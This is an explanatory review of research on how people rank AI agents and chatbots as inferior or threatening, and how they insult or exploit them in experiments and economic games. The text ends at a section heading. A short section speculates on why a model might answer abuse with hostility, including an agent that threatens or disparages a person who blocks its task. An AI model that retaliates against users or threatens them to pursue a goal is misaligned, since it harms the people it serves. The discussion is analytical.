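# Human status perceptions of AI agents and reciprocal hostility between people and machines

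## Status, threat, mistreatment and retaliation defined

People assign status to machines as well as to one another. Some see a chatbot or robot as a tool that deserves no courtesy, some see it as a rival for their work, and some see it as both. Social psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers study these judgements and the behaviour that accompanies them, and have more recently begun to study how AI systems respond to this treatment.

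Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot about a refund, gets a wrong answer twice, and calls the chatbot a useless piece of junk. The chatbot might apologize, insult the customer or end the conversation. The customer might then calm down, leave or type something worse. This exchange has four steps: a person judges the machine's status, the person treats it accordingly, the machine responds, and people react to the response.

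Each step in this sequence can fail to lead to the next. A customer who insults a machine may be furious about a cancelled flight and would have insulted a human clerk too. To show that people's judgement of a machine drives how they treat it, researchers have to change what people believe about the machine while keeping its behaviour constant. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes one such design, a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues. Participants played a repeated cooperation game with a human or a bot, and the experimenters told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots elicited more cooperation than humans did, but lost that advantage when participants learned they were playing with bots.

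Testing the machine's response also requires comparing the same model on the same task with and without abuse. To test the human reaction, researchers have to vary the machine's reply and observe what people do next. Even good evidence for every link would not show that the whole chain occurs in a single exchange. Researchers would need to follow the same people and the same machine over several rounds to show that.

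### Status, power, competence and moral standing

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person. On their account, people earn status by seeming to have abilities that matter to the people around them and seeming willing to use them to help others. A brilliant colleague who never helps anyone may rank low. Because status depends on how others see a person, someone who is confident but incompetent can have high status, and the same woman can rank high at work and low in her family.

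Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, distinguish power, which they tie to control over valued resources, from status, which they tie to respect. People defer to the powerful because they have to, but defer willingly to those with high status. A supervisor who got the job through nepotism may have a lot of power but little respect, and the same is probably true of software that sets warehouse shifts.

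Competence means ability, and it does not guarantee rank. A chess program can beat every living player without anyone deferring to it outside chess.

Moral standing is the degree to which something's interests count for their own sake. A newborn baby has full moral standing even though it can do almost nothing. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses the common image of a moral circle, a boundary around everything that people think they owe fair treatment. People routinely leave AI systems outside it, though some express concern for the systems' welfare. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reviews survey research which found that people place AI systems within a fairly narrow range of mind and moral status, on a scale that also includes rocks and humans. Opinions of particular systems still differ a good deal within that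 range.

The word "status" is hard to apply to a machine. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, leave the definition of an AI system's status open and suggest that it might reflect the system's developers or its elegance. Part of the difficulty is that human status works as an exchange. As Anderson and colleagues describe it, people show respect partly to get help in return. A user who expects a chatbot to help anyway has little reason to show it respect.

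People still seem able to rank machines. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes a chat group whose members, unprompted, sorted AI systems into two tiers, treating generic models as tools and personalised agents with their own identities as social participants. This is one incident in one group, so it shows that such rankings happen but not how common they are.

### Two kinds of threat

Intergroup threat theory explains hostility between groups by the dangers that members of one group (the ingroup) see in another (the outgroup). It separates realistic threats from symbolic ones. Stephan and Stephan (2016), in *Intergroup Threats*, define a realistic threat as a perceived danger of tangible harm, such as injury, economic loss or theft. A symbolic threat is a perceived danger to a group's values or identity. With machines, the symbolic threat is usually to human uniqueness, and "identity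 threat" is the plainer name for it.

Gray, Yam and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, apply both ideas to automation. Realistic threat fits the Luddites, who smashed factory machines during the industrial revolution, and the French supermarket workers who protested against automation by blocking doors and tipping over shopping carts. Identity threat fits the collective gasp when a computer beats a grandmaster at chess or Go, though such a win puts hardly anyone out of work. Both kinds of threat depend on perception, so people can feel threatened even when there is little objective danger.

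Status threat is a more personal sense that another's success lowers one's own rank. A translator might lose clients to a language model, feel that language no longer sets humans apart, and notice that friends have stopped admiring her skill. Of these, only the loss of admiration is a status threat. Machines may not provoke status threat as strongly as people do. Gray and colleagues cite studies in which participants who imagined losing their own job preferred being replaced by a robot to being replaced by a person, apparently because people compare themselves less with robots.

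Stephan and Stephan acknowledge that they are speculating about causes and consequences, and that nearly all the research comes from Western countries. The theory also concerns groups of people, so extending it to machines assumes that people see AI as an outgroup. Pauketat and colleagues report that they do.

### Warmth, competence and what predicts them

Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) set out the stereotype content model in *A model of (often mixed) stereotype content*. In this model, people want to know whether a stranger means well (warmth) and can act on those intentions (competence). According to the model, they infer both from social position, taking high status as a sign of competence and competition as a sign of coldness.

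Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008), in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, review the evidence from human groups. Across American samples, the average correlation between a group's perceived status and its perceived competence was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. The average correlation between competition and warmth was only −0.29. In samples from other countries, the correlations were 0.77 and −0.17, respectively. The evidence therefore supports the model's link between status and competence much more strongly than its link between competition and warmth.

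Correlations don't show which way the inference runs, so the researchers also ran experiments. In one, students read about a fictitious immigrant group. They rated the group as more competent when it was described as having high status, and as less warm when it was described as behaving competitively. In another, the experimenters shuffled cards to decide which student would be "boss" and which "subordinate" in a trivia game. Players still rated the boss as more competent, and denied that the game's set-up had influenced them.

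In *Forecasting the Primary Dimension of Social Perception*, Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt (2015) responded to criticism of the competition half by widening it to include realistic and symbolic threat. This connects the two theories, because a group that seems to endanger people's livelihoods or identity will also seem cold to them.

The surveys measured status by prestigious jobs, economic success and education, which is closer to social class than to respect. This measure is hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no salary or degree. McKee and colleagues nonetheless found the model's two dimensions in people's impressions of AI systems, which participants rated as more competent than warm.

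### Inferior and threatening at once

People judge competence and warmth separately, so someone of low status can still look like a rival. Cuddy and colleagues give the example of welfare recipients, whom many Americans regard as both low in status and a drain on everyone else. A stereotype can also change on one dimension but not the other. Americans saw the Chinese migrants who built railroads in the nineteenth century as neither competent nor trustworthy, but came to see later Chinese migrants as competent, perhaps excessively so, and still not warm.

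People can easily hold the same mixture of attitudes toward a machine. A copywriter may think a chatbot's prose is worthless and still fear losing commissions to it, because clients will accept worthless prose if it is cheap enough. Another may admire the prose, fear the chatbot for that reason, and still feel that it deserves no consideration.

Cuddy and colleagues match each combination of judgements with an emotion and a typical pattern of treatment:

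| Judgement | Emotion | Predicted treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Admiration | Help and willing association |
| Warm but not competent | Pity | Help mixed with neglect |
| Competent but not warm | Envy | Convenient cooperation, with attack when society is under stress |
| Neither warm nor competent | Contempt | Neglect and attack |

Low competence predicts neglect and exclusion, while low warmth predicts attack. A telephone survey of 571 American adults supported both links, but it relied on respondents' descriptions of how Americans in general treat each group, not on observed treatment.

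Exploitation is one of two kinds of behaviour toward machines that fit this scheme badly. The scheme does not include it, and low competence explains it poorly anyway, since there is little to gain from exploiting something useless. A better explanation, from Yasseri and colleagues, is that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. Someone who ranks a machine as a mere tool can take everything it offers without feeling obliged to give anything back.

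Avoidance is also hard to classify, because the scheme treats it as a response to low competence, yet people also avoid what frightens them. Cuddy and colleagues cite research in which people felt anger, which leads to attack, when they thought their own group was stronger than a hostile outgroup, and fear when they thought their group was weaker. By that logic, a threatened person might kick a small robot on the pavement but avoid a powerful AI system.

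Across the groups in the survey, contempt correlated with attack at 0.93 and envy at only 0.22, though a later study found that envy leads to attack through anger. An attack on a machine, such as a kick, is therefore weak evidence on its own that the attacker felt threatened, because contempt could also explain it.

### Mistreatment and retaliation

Mistreatment of a machine means insulting, threatening, exploiting, unfairly excluding or physically attacking it, whether or not it can be harmed. The word "clanker", which spread online, is a slur for robots and AI systems. Calling a delivery robot a "clanker" is mistreatment even if the robot has no inner life.

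Reciprocity is answering behaviour in kind, good for good or bad for bad, and game theorists have studied when it is advantageous. Retaliation is a narrower term for hostile behaviour directed at the source of earlier mistreatment. A chatbot that is rude to everybody is not retaliating, nor is one that gives worse answers to the next customer after a different customer mistreats it. In escalation, each side's response is more hostile than the behaviour it answers, so an exchange of equally harsh insults does not qualify. Disengagement is a model's withdrawal from a task or conversation. It is soft if the user can resume, for instance by rephrasing a request, and hard if the user cannot.

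Stephan and Stephan note that groups of people who feel threatened often turn to aggression and discrimination, and that the targets may retaliate. Whether a machine does anything comparable depends on how it produces its words.

### Where hostile output could come from

A language model, the basis of current chatbots, is an AI system trained to continue text. The text it works from is called its context, and includes the instructions of the operator (the company or person who set it up), the conversation so far and sometimes documents. The model uses the context to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks one, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of human writing, then train it further to write as a helpful assistant.

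That assistant is a persona, the character the model writes as in a given context. With other instructions, the same model will write as a patient tutor or a surly pirate. In an AI agent, some of the text consists of commands that software carries out, such as sending an email or publishing a web page, so hostile text can lead to hostile actions. The results of each command return to the context for the next step.

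An insult becomes part of a model's context and changes the probabilities of everything the model writes next. This is enough to make the model's reply depend on how the user treats it, but it doesn't explain why the reply would turn hostile. There are four main possible explanations.

One possible cause is imitation. Human writing is full of quarrels in which one insult follows another, and a model that has learned those patterns may continue them. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) starts from the similar idea that models trained on human text may reproduce human social dynamics, but its results show that they do so imperfectly. When the experimenters gave high status to the weaker of two models, the label had no effect, and the two deferred to each other about equally often. In *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, one personalised agent in a group chat joked about a "robot uprising"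 and another replied "no promises". Science fiction in the training data is enough to explain that exchange. If imitation is the cause, a model's hostility should vary with how hostile people's writing would be in the same situation.

Hostility may also come from the persona or the operator's instructions, as when an operator tells a chatbot to be sarcastic and never to back down. If the instructions are available, this is the easiest explanation to check, by repeating the conversation without them and seeing whether the hostility goes away. Instructions often work together with imitation, since a few words can lead a chatbot to imitate a whole style of human quarrelling.

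An agent pursuing a goal might instead threaten or disparage someone because that person is blocking its task. It should then be as hostile to a courteous person who blocks the task as to a rude one, and show no hostility to a rude person who doesn't block it.

The last candidate is felt grievance, in which the system suffers or resents its treatment and its output expresses this. A transcript cannot show whether the feeling is real, because a model that has learned from human complaints can produce a moving one without feeling anything. Pauketat and colleagues wrote in 2025 that experts agree no sentient AI exists yet, though most think it possible. Many laypeople believe that it already exists or will before 2030. Yasseri and colleagues distinguish a machine's observable behaviour from the intentions people read into it. Likewise, the word "retaliation", applied to a machine, describes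 its behaviour and leaves open whether it feels anything. Believing that a machine has a grievance can still affect how people treat it. Customers may apologise to a chatbot they think is hurt, or want it switched off if they think it is malicious.

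## Experiments on whether people see machines as inferior or threatening

Most of the evidence on how people rank machines comes from experiments in which participants read about an AI system, watch a robot or play a game with a program, and then fill in rating scales. This method is good for finding what causes people to rate machines as they do, but weaker for studying how people treat machines, because few of these experiments let participants do anything to the machine.

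Many of the results use a measure called d, the gap between two groups' average answers in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

### Warmth, competence and choices in a game

McKee and colleagues ran nine studies with 3,300 online participants. The first three, with 30 people each, tested whether people treat AI systems as social actors. Participants saw more intention, and more of a mind, in AI systems such as virtual assistants and game-playing programs than in ordinary tools with similar uses. They said they would be more polite to the AI systems than to the tools, but felt no more gratitude to them. The politeness may be a habit from dealing with people, in which case it is weak evidence of respect.

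In a later study, 154 people rated the warmth and competence of systems such as Siri, AlphaGo and Netflix's film recommender on five-point scales. Competence ratings were higher overall (d = 0.72), but ratings varied with the system's role. Virtual assistants and game-playing programs scored almost the same for competence (3.68 and 3.65), while the assistants scored higher for warmth (3.11 against 2.66). When other participants described AI systems in their own words, they wrote more about competence than warmth, whereas people usually do the opposite when describing human groups.

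The same 154 people also judged each system's status, its autonomy and how far its interests matched those of the humans it dealt with. Shared interests predicted warmth, with a regression coefficient of 0.42, where 0 would mean no association. Autonomy predicted competence at 0.25, and status predicted it at only 0.11. This last figure is not directly comparable with the much higher correlation of 0.81 between status and competence in American surveys of human groups, because the surveys compare group averages, which smooths out the noise in individual answers. Participants also had to decide for themselves what status means for a system such as a film recommender.

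McKee and colleagues followed up with two experiments that used short fictional descriptions of AI systems but did not vary status. In the first, some of the 901 participants read about a system designed to find helping people rewarding, and the others read about one with different goals. The descriptions changed perceived shared interests only slightly (3.31 against 3.15) and had a similarly small effect on perceived warmth. In the second, with 903 other participants, describing a system as able to act without a prompt raised its perceived autonomy from 2.80 to 3.42, and people who saw more autonomy also saw more competence.

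The last study put money at stake. Each of 1,040 participants played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do best if both cooperate but each is tempted not to. Every round, the participant and an AI co-player each received 10 tokens and chose how many to give away. The software multiplied every gift by five, so a player's payoff was:

payoff = 10 − tokens given + 5 × tokens received

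The players each ended with 50 tokens if both gave everything and 10 if both gave nothing. A player who gave nothing to a partner who gave everything ended with 60, and the partner ended with none. Each token was worth one cent.

The researchers trained three kinds of co-player, which gave different weights to the human's payoff. Participants rated the kind that gave it the most weight at 3.08 for warmth and the kind that gave it the least at 2.26. They also rated co-players that moved without waiting for a button press as more competent than those that waited (3.68 against 3.36).

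Warmth ratings predicted how much people gave in the first round, with an odds ratio of 1.16, where 1 would mean no relation. Competence ratings did not. In the second round, the odds ratios were 1.39 for warmth and 1.13 for competence, but participants had by then seen how generous their co-player was, so the stronger link with warmth may just reflect reciprocity. The first-round result avoids this problem, though the effect is modest. It suggests that people share more with a machine when they think it is on their side, and that their view of its ability matters little. Keeping tokens is also much milder than hostility.

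### Giving a machine a higher or lower rank

Experimenters can vary a machine's status directly by changing its job title. Companies often call their chatbots "assistants", on the theory that customers like a humble helper. Yanit (2025), in *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?*, tested this in three experiments with about 300 people each, giving a conversational AI either a low-status title or a senior one such as "manager" or "teacher". People were more willing to use the AI with the senior title for household tasks and tutoring. For managing credit, where a mistake could do real damage, they were less willing to use it and saw it as less humanlike and less competent.

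Yanit's explanation is that customers who lack expertise feel outranked by a high-status machine and protect their own standing by seeing it as less human. If so, a threat to people's status would lead them to rate the machine lower. A more ordinary explanation is that a senior title suggests the AI will decide alone, whereas "assistant" suggests a human will make the final decision, and customers reasonably dislike leaving a decision about their credit to a machine. Yanit tested whether warmth, control or risk could account for the results and found that the path through humanlikeness and competence still held. However, none of those measures captures a feeling of lost status, so the defensive motive remains a conjecture.

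People can also think less of a machine because of what someone else did to it. *Head and Heart* (Grundke, 2023), a doctoral thesis on reactions to sophisticated robots, describes two online experiments in which 559 and 396 participants watched videos of a robot. Grundke expected that seeing a human harm the robot would create empathy and reduce people's dislike of robots with humanlike minds. Instead, people's aversion depended on the robot's apparent incompetence and failure, and it mattered little that the human had caused the failure. Bad treatment may therefore lower a machine's status as well as result from it. If someone trips a robot, for example, bystanders may think less of it because it looks clumsy.

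### Machines that act on their own

Autonomy makes machines look more capable, and it can also make them look more dangerous. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. Viewers who were told the robots were autonomous rated robots in general as a greater realistic threat and a greater threat to human identity. They also had more negative attitudes toward robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

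Both kinds of threat statistically helped explain these attitudes, and realistic threat was often the stronger factor. Concern about safety and livelihoods therefore seems to matter at least as much as wounded pride in being human. However, a robot that can ignore orders is both independent and potentially disobedient, and viewers may have reacted mostly to the disobedience.

Stories about intelligent machines tend to combine independence with feeling. Pauketat and colleagues tried to separate the two, defining autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. They first ran pilot studies with 374 adults on how laypeople understand the words, then four experiments with another 2,702 American adults.

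Participants read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations, solves problems and looks up information. The autonomous version could turn itself on at any time. When a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, it switched itself on, abandoned its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. The version without autonomy stayed off until somebody needed a calculation. The sentient version felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content long afterwards, while the non-sentient version felt nothing.

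Everyone then read about Corion's day at work. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. Participants answered all the questions after reading this story of mild mistreatment.

Participants rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general. One scale measured moral consideration, with items on whether robots and AIs deserve respect and whether damaging them without their consent is wrong. A second covered whether fairness applies to them. A third measured perceived harm, for instance to future generations, and a fourth measured support for bans on advanced AI.

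The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The other two varied both, so a quarter of participants read about a Corion with neither capacity, a quarter about one with both, and the rest about one with just autonomy or just sentience. The table gives the size of each effect as d. For the two larger experiments, the values are calculated from the published test statistics.

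| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy on perceived harm | Sentience on perceived harm | Autonomy on moral treatment | Sentience on moral treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | not tested | 0.44 | not tested |
| 2 | 256 | not tested | 0.32 | not tested | 0.24 (not significant) |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | no clear effect | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | no clear effect | 0.24 | 0.28 |

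Describing Corion as autonomous raised perceived harm in every experiment, but the effect was small, and close to zero in the largest sample. Describing it as sentient raised perceived harm only in the second experiment, where the text did not mention autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people assume a sentient machine is also autonomous. Their data fit this explanation, since describing Corion as sentient greatly raised its perceived autonomy (d = 1.64).

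Moral consideration rose with both sentience and autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience had the greater influence. The third experiment clearly supports this, but the difference was slight in the fourth, and comparing the first two suggests, if anything, that autonomy had more influence. Their pooled estimates (an average d of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy) are a poor guide to moral consideration because they cover all the outcomes, including very large effects on how much mind people saw in Corion.

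The fourth experiment also showed that people gave AI the least moral consideration when Corion had neither capacity. They did not give AI significantly more when Corion had both capacities than when it had one. A machine may need only one humanlike capacity for people to rank it above mere tools.

Autonomy raised both perceived threat and moral consideration, so people can become more wary of machines while also becoming more inclined to think they deserve decent treatment. This complicates any account in which threat leads directly to mistreatment. A person who fears an independent machine might treat it more carefully, out of prudence or moral concern.

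Sentience increased support for bans in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and had no effect in the fourth, while autonomy never affected it. ChatGPT's release between the second and third experiments may have changed what people had in mind, or the explicit labels "autonomy" and "sentience" may have conflicted with their assumptions. Removing the labels in the fourth experiment did not restore the increase seen in the second.

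### Losing to a machine

None of these machines had competed with the participants. In Grundke's two workplace experiments, participants believed that a machine had beaten them.

The first experiment involved 104 students, mostly women, who each joined a video call with an experimenter and NAO, a small humanoid robot. The student and the robot had to solve 40 word puzzles together, in five rounds of eight. In each puzzle, the student saw a pair of words and picked the best match from five options. Whoever contributed more would get priority in a raffle for €25, so the two were competing as well as working together. The experimenter secretly controlled NAO's remarks, and the feedback was fake. Half the students were told that they had supplied 80% of the solutions, and half that the robot had.

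Students then rated statements such as "Soon, this robot will have higher status at work than I will have" on a seven-point scale. Those who had supposedly lost scored 3.64 for status threat, while those who had supposedly won scored 2.56, a large difference (d = 0.89).

Grundke expected threatened students to do worse on the puzzles and be less willing to interact with the robot. This fit research finding that employees tend to sabotage rival colleagues who seriously threaten their status. But losing to NAO had no detectable effect on students' performance in the last two rounds or on their willingness to interact with it. Students who felt more threatened were, if anything, slightly more willing to interact with the robot (a correlation of 0.22).

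NAO's cute looks might have made the students view it more favorably, so Grundke repeated the experiment online with 589 German participants and an AI that had no body. As before, losing raised status threat, from 2.39 to 2.96 (d = 0.40), but this time it also raised willingness to interact, from 4.12 to 4.79. The correlation between threat and willingness was 0.27.

The most likely explanation is usefulness. Participants who had lost to the AI rated it as more useful than those who had beaten it (5.25 against 3.64), and usefulness correlated with willingness to use it at 0.68, much more strongly than threat did. Once Grundke took usefulness into account, the indirect effect of losing on willingness through threat was no longer statistically clear. An AI that is good enough to threaten a worker's standing is also good enough to be useful. The experiments therefore show that people can feel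 threatened by a machine and still want to use it, but not that feeling threatened makes them friendlier to machines.

This suggests that threat does not always lead to avoidance or hostility. The result fits the stereotype content model's prediction that people cooperate with envied groups when it is convenient, although Grundke did not measure envy. The model also predicts that people attack such groups under social stress, but a puzzle contest with a raffle is not very stressful. Losing priority in a draw for €25 is a much smaller loss than a translator suffers when clients leave for a chatbot.

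Even the losers' average scores for status threat were below the midpoint of the scale. Willingness to interact with a machine is also a poor measure of how well people treat it. A manager may gladly use a tireless AI agent, but load it with work and swear at it when it fails. To test whether status threat leads to mistreatment, an experimenter would have to give the losers a chance to insult, exploit or exclude the machine that beat them.

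Part of the discomfort may come from abilities that humans lack. In two other online experiments by Grundke, with 335 and 536 participants, people found robots that could read thoughts eerier than robots that could read emotions. People are used to others reading their emotions, but no human can read thoughts.

### How machines change the ranking of people

A machine can also lower people's status by managing them, even if it doesn't outperform them. In *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2023) asked 229 full-time American workers to describe their status at work and then imagine that an AI-based algorithm had replaced their human boss. The workers expected others to respect them less under the algorithm. In a further study, people who considered remote jobs with algorithmic managers expected to lose status, which helped explain why they also expected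 to feel bad about the jobs.

People seem to assign lower status to workers managed by an algorithm because they have a low opinion of algorithms. They assumed that if an algorithm could manage a job, the job must be simple, and that someone doing simple work must have less valuable skills. They applied this reasoning to themselves and to others. Jago and colleagues then used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to build a manager that gave participants instructions, feedback and payments during a brainstorming task. Participants who worked under it still inferred lower status.

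Jago and colleagues describe a way for a machine to be both inferior and threatening. A courier who thinks the app that assigns deliveries is stupid may feel degraded because taking orders from something stupid looks bad. A more impressive algorithm might reduce this kind of threat, whereas in Grundke's experiments a more impressive machine made people feel more threatened. But Jago and colleagues measured only the status of the people involved, not how much the workers respected the algorithm or whether they would have treated it badly.

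*Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,128 Chinese participants in total, on whether robots change how much people like hierarchy in general. The idea is that people who feel they are losing control of their lives look for order elsewhere, and a strict hierarchy offers it because everyone knows their place.

Dolan (2026), in *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort in unequal social structures*, describes experiments in which people read an article that either warned of robots replacing human workers or dismissed robots as a fad. In one, with 270 people, readers of the warning felt less control over their lives, and people who felt less control had a stronger preference for hierarchy. In a second, 400 people read the articles and then wrote about either a time when they had been in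 control or an ordinary routine. The warning increased the preference for hierarchy only among those who wrote about a routine. The second experiment is better evidence that control matters, because the researchers varied people's sense of control themselves.

In the remaining experiment, some of the 458 participants watched videos of robots moving boxes, opening doors and holding conversations, while others watched robots struggle with the same basic tasks. Each participant then read an essay that described society either as well prepared for AI, with robust laws, or as disordered and unprepared. Watching capable robots increased the preference for hierarchy only among those who read about a disordered society.

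Participants rated a hierarchy among people, as in a workplace. The experiments did not test whether they also wanted robots kept at the bottom. Feng Yu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that Chinese culture is relatively accepting of hierarchy and that Western participants might react differently. Yu added that participants may have mixed up robots with AI in general.

People who feel threatened by machines may become less willing to help other people. In *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*, Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025) analysed answers from 27,901 people in a 2017 Eurobarometer, a survey run for the European Union, and found that those who saw robots as more threatening also scored lower on a measure of donations. This correlation could have other causes, such as poverty, which might make people both worried about robots and unable to give. But in further studies, including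 experiments with imagined situations, Xu and colleagues found that robot threat raised collective anxiety, which in turn reduced people's willingness to help. The reduction mainly affected help for members of outgroups, so a worker who feels threatened by a robot might become less generous to immigrants, for example.

### Fear of AI and the rank of a particular machine

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey measures how common these attitudes are outside experiments by asking representative samples of American adults about the dangers of AI and its moral standing. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,500 people in 2021 and 2023 and found surprisingly high levels of moral concern for AI. Moral concern and perceived threat both rose between the two years, which is consistent with the Corion experiments, where greater fear was not accompanied by less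 moral concern.

In a 2021 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, 51% of respondents thought AI might harm them personally, and 69% thought it might harm people in the United States. In 2023, 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Despite the arrival of ChatGPT between the two surveys, only nine of the 93 measures compared changed significantly, including perceived threat and the belief that current AI systems can think analytically.

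In its 2024 survey, the Sentience Institute compared a national sample with users of Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The Prolific users expressed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. Pauketat and colleagues recruited all their participants there, and McKee and colleagues recruited some of theirs. This matters less when comparing groups within an experiment, since they come from the same pool. But average fear of AI and moral concern for it are probably lower in those experiments than among the American public.

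The surveys mostly measure fear of AI as a technology, not how people rank a particular machine. Someone may believe that AI could end humanity and still regard the chatbot on their phone as a harmless gadget. A programmer who is relaxed about AI in general may resent an agent whose code gets more praise than his own.

Grundke's online experiment gives some evidence that people's sense of status threat from AI is separate from their general attitude to it. Participants rated their general attitude before the contest. Those with a more favourable attitude felt somewhat less status threat (a correlation of −0.24), but losing to the AI made people feel threatened even when the analysis accounted for this attitude.

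McKee and colleagues' ratings also varied considerably within the category of AI. For example, voice assistants and game-playing programs differed in warmth. The chat group in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* went further and defended the higher rank of the personalised agents it favoured. Its members may have held any view of AI as a technology.

People's opinion of one machine can affect their opinion of others. After Pauketat and colleagues described a single fictional assistant to participants, the participants changed their answers about robots and AIs in general. Złotowski and colleagues saw the same change after showing people one video. A bad experience with one delivery robot may well make someone more wary of all of them.

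Seeing machines as inferior and seeing them as threatening probably lead to different behaviour. In Pauketat and colleagues' four experiments, people who saw AI as more harmful were more likely to support bans on advanced AI, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. A ban applies to the technology as a whole, and someone can support one without mistreating any particular machine. Insults and unfair deals are aimed at a particular machine, so how people rank that machine should matter more. Even so, an earnings penalty for players labelled as AI, or a kick at a delivery robot, could come from either attitude. To tell which, researchers would have to ask people separately about AI in general and about the machine in front of them.

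## A bargaining game in which some players were labelled as AI

Economic games let researchers see how people treat a machine when money is at stake. A player can share with the machine, take advantage of it or leave it out of a deal, and each choice affects what both sides earn. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, labelled some human players as AI and measured how much the label cost them. Earlier experiments had found that people exploit machines and had tested some possible reasons.

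### Earlier experiments on exploiting machines

In a dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the split. De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2014), in *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, gave each of 47 participants 20 lottery tickets to share with a computer program and 20 to share with what they believed was another person. On average, participants gave 32.6% of the tickets to the supposed person and 15.4% to the program. In a second experiment, 184 people each had only one kind of partner, and the gap was smaller (20.6% against 15.4%).

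The receiver could not refuse an offer, so participants did not have to guess how a machine would react to a low one. But the experimenters had told them that nobody would get the prize if a program won the lottery. Participants may therefore have kept tickets to avoid wasting them, rather than because they held programs in low regard.

People might also be selfish toward machines because they expect machines to be selfish first. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested this in nine experiments. They told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, and programmed the AI to cooperate as often as human players had.

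In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first player gets nothing. Among second players whose partner had trusted them, 75% chose the even split with a human but only 34% did with an AI. They had not expected the AI to be more selfish than a human, and when they chose, they already knew that it had cooperated.

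Three other games gave participants no such information, because both players chose at the same time:

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

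Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that both players get nothing if both are selfish. The differences in cooperation were statistically significant in every game except Stag Hunt, but none of the differences in expectations was.

Stag Hunt is the most useful of these games for studying rivalry. A player who abandons a cooperative partner gets 50 points instead of 100, but the partner gets nothing. Someone who badly wanted to beat a machine might give up the 50 points, but most participants did not. Among those who expected their partner to cooperate, 98% cooperated with a human and 91% with an AI. Karpus and colleagues attribute this small difference to participants being less confident in their predictions about the AI. People seem to exploit machines mainly when they gain from it, which suggests they are more indifferent to the machine than hostile toward it.

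Guilt may be part of the reason. In Karpus and colleagues' last experiment, the partner could do the participant a favour that brought the partner no extra reward and left it open to exploitation. Of the participants who received the favour, 43% returned it when the partner was human and 22% when the partner was an AI. Participants who exploited the AI reported less guilt than those who exploited a human. This fits the earlier conclusion of *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016).

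Researchers disagree about whether this is prejudice against an outgroup. De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch argue that people favour humans as members of their own group. In their later experiments, putting participants on a team with programs cancelled this preference. Also giving the programs faces of the participant's own ethnicity, and the human outsiders faces of a different one, reversed it. Karpus and colleagues reply that people usually cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation from them, whereas their participants expected as much from AI as from humans. This is a good reason to doubt that bias against AI works in the same way as bias against human outsiders, but it doesn't show that people see machines as part of their own group.

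People's readiness to exploit machines also varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of 604 people from the earlier American experiments. In the Trust game, 56% of Japanese second players cooperated with an AI and 66% with a human, a much smaller gap than the American one. In the prisoner's dilemma, 42% of Japanese players cooperated with an AI and 41% with a human.

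Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7. Guilt may restrain people in Japan, but participants reported it after making their choices, so the link is only a correlation. The Japanese sample was also too small to show that exploitation is absent there. The researchers calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of the size they observed. The evidence that Japanese participants exploited AI less than Americans did is stronger, but it comes mainly from the Trust game.

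How a machine behaves also affects how much people cooperate with it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), people exchanged messages and played with agents based on language models, knowing that the agents were machines. They cooperated with fair agents about as much as with humans, but less with selfish agents and with agents that always cooperated, perhaps because people exploit unlimited generosity.

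### Three players and twelve points

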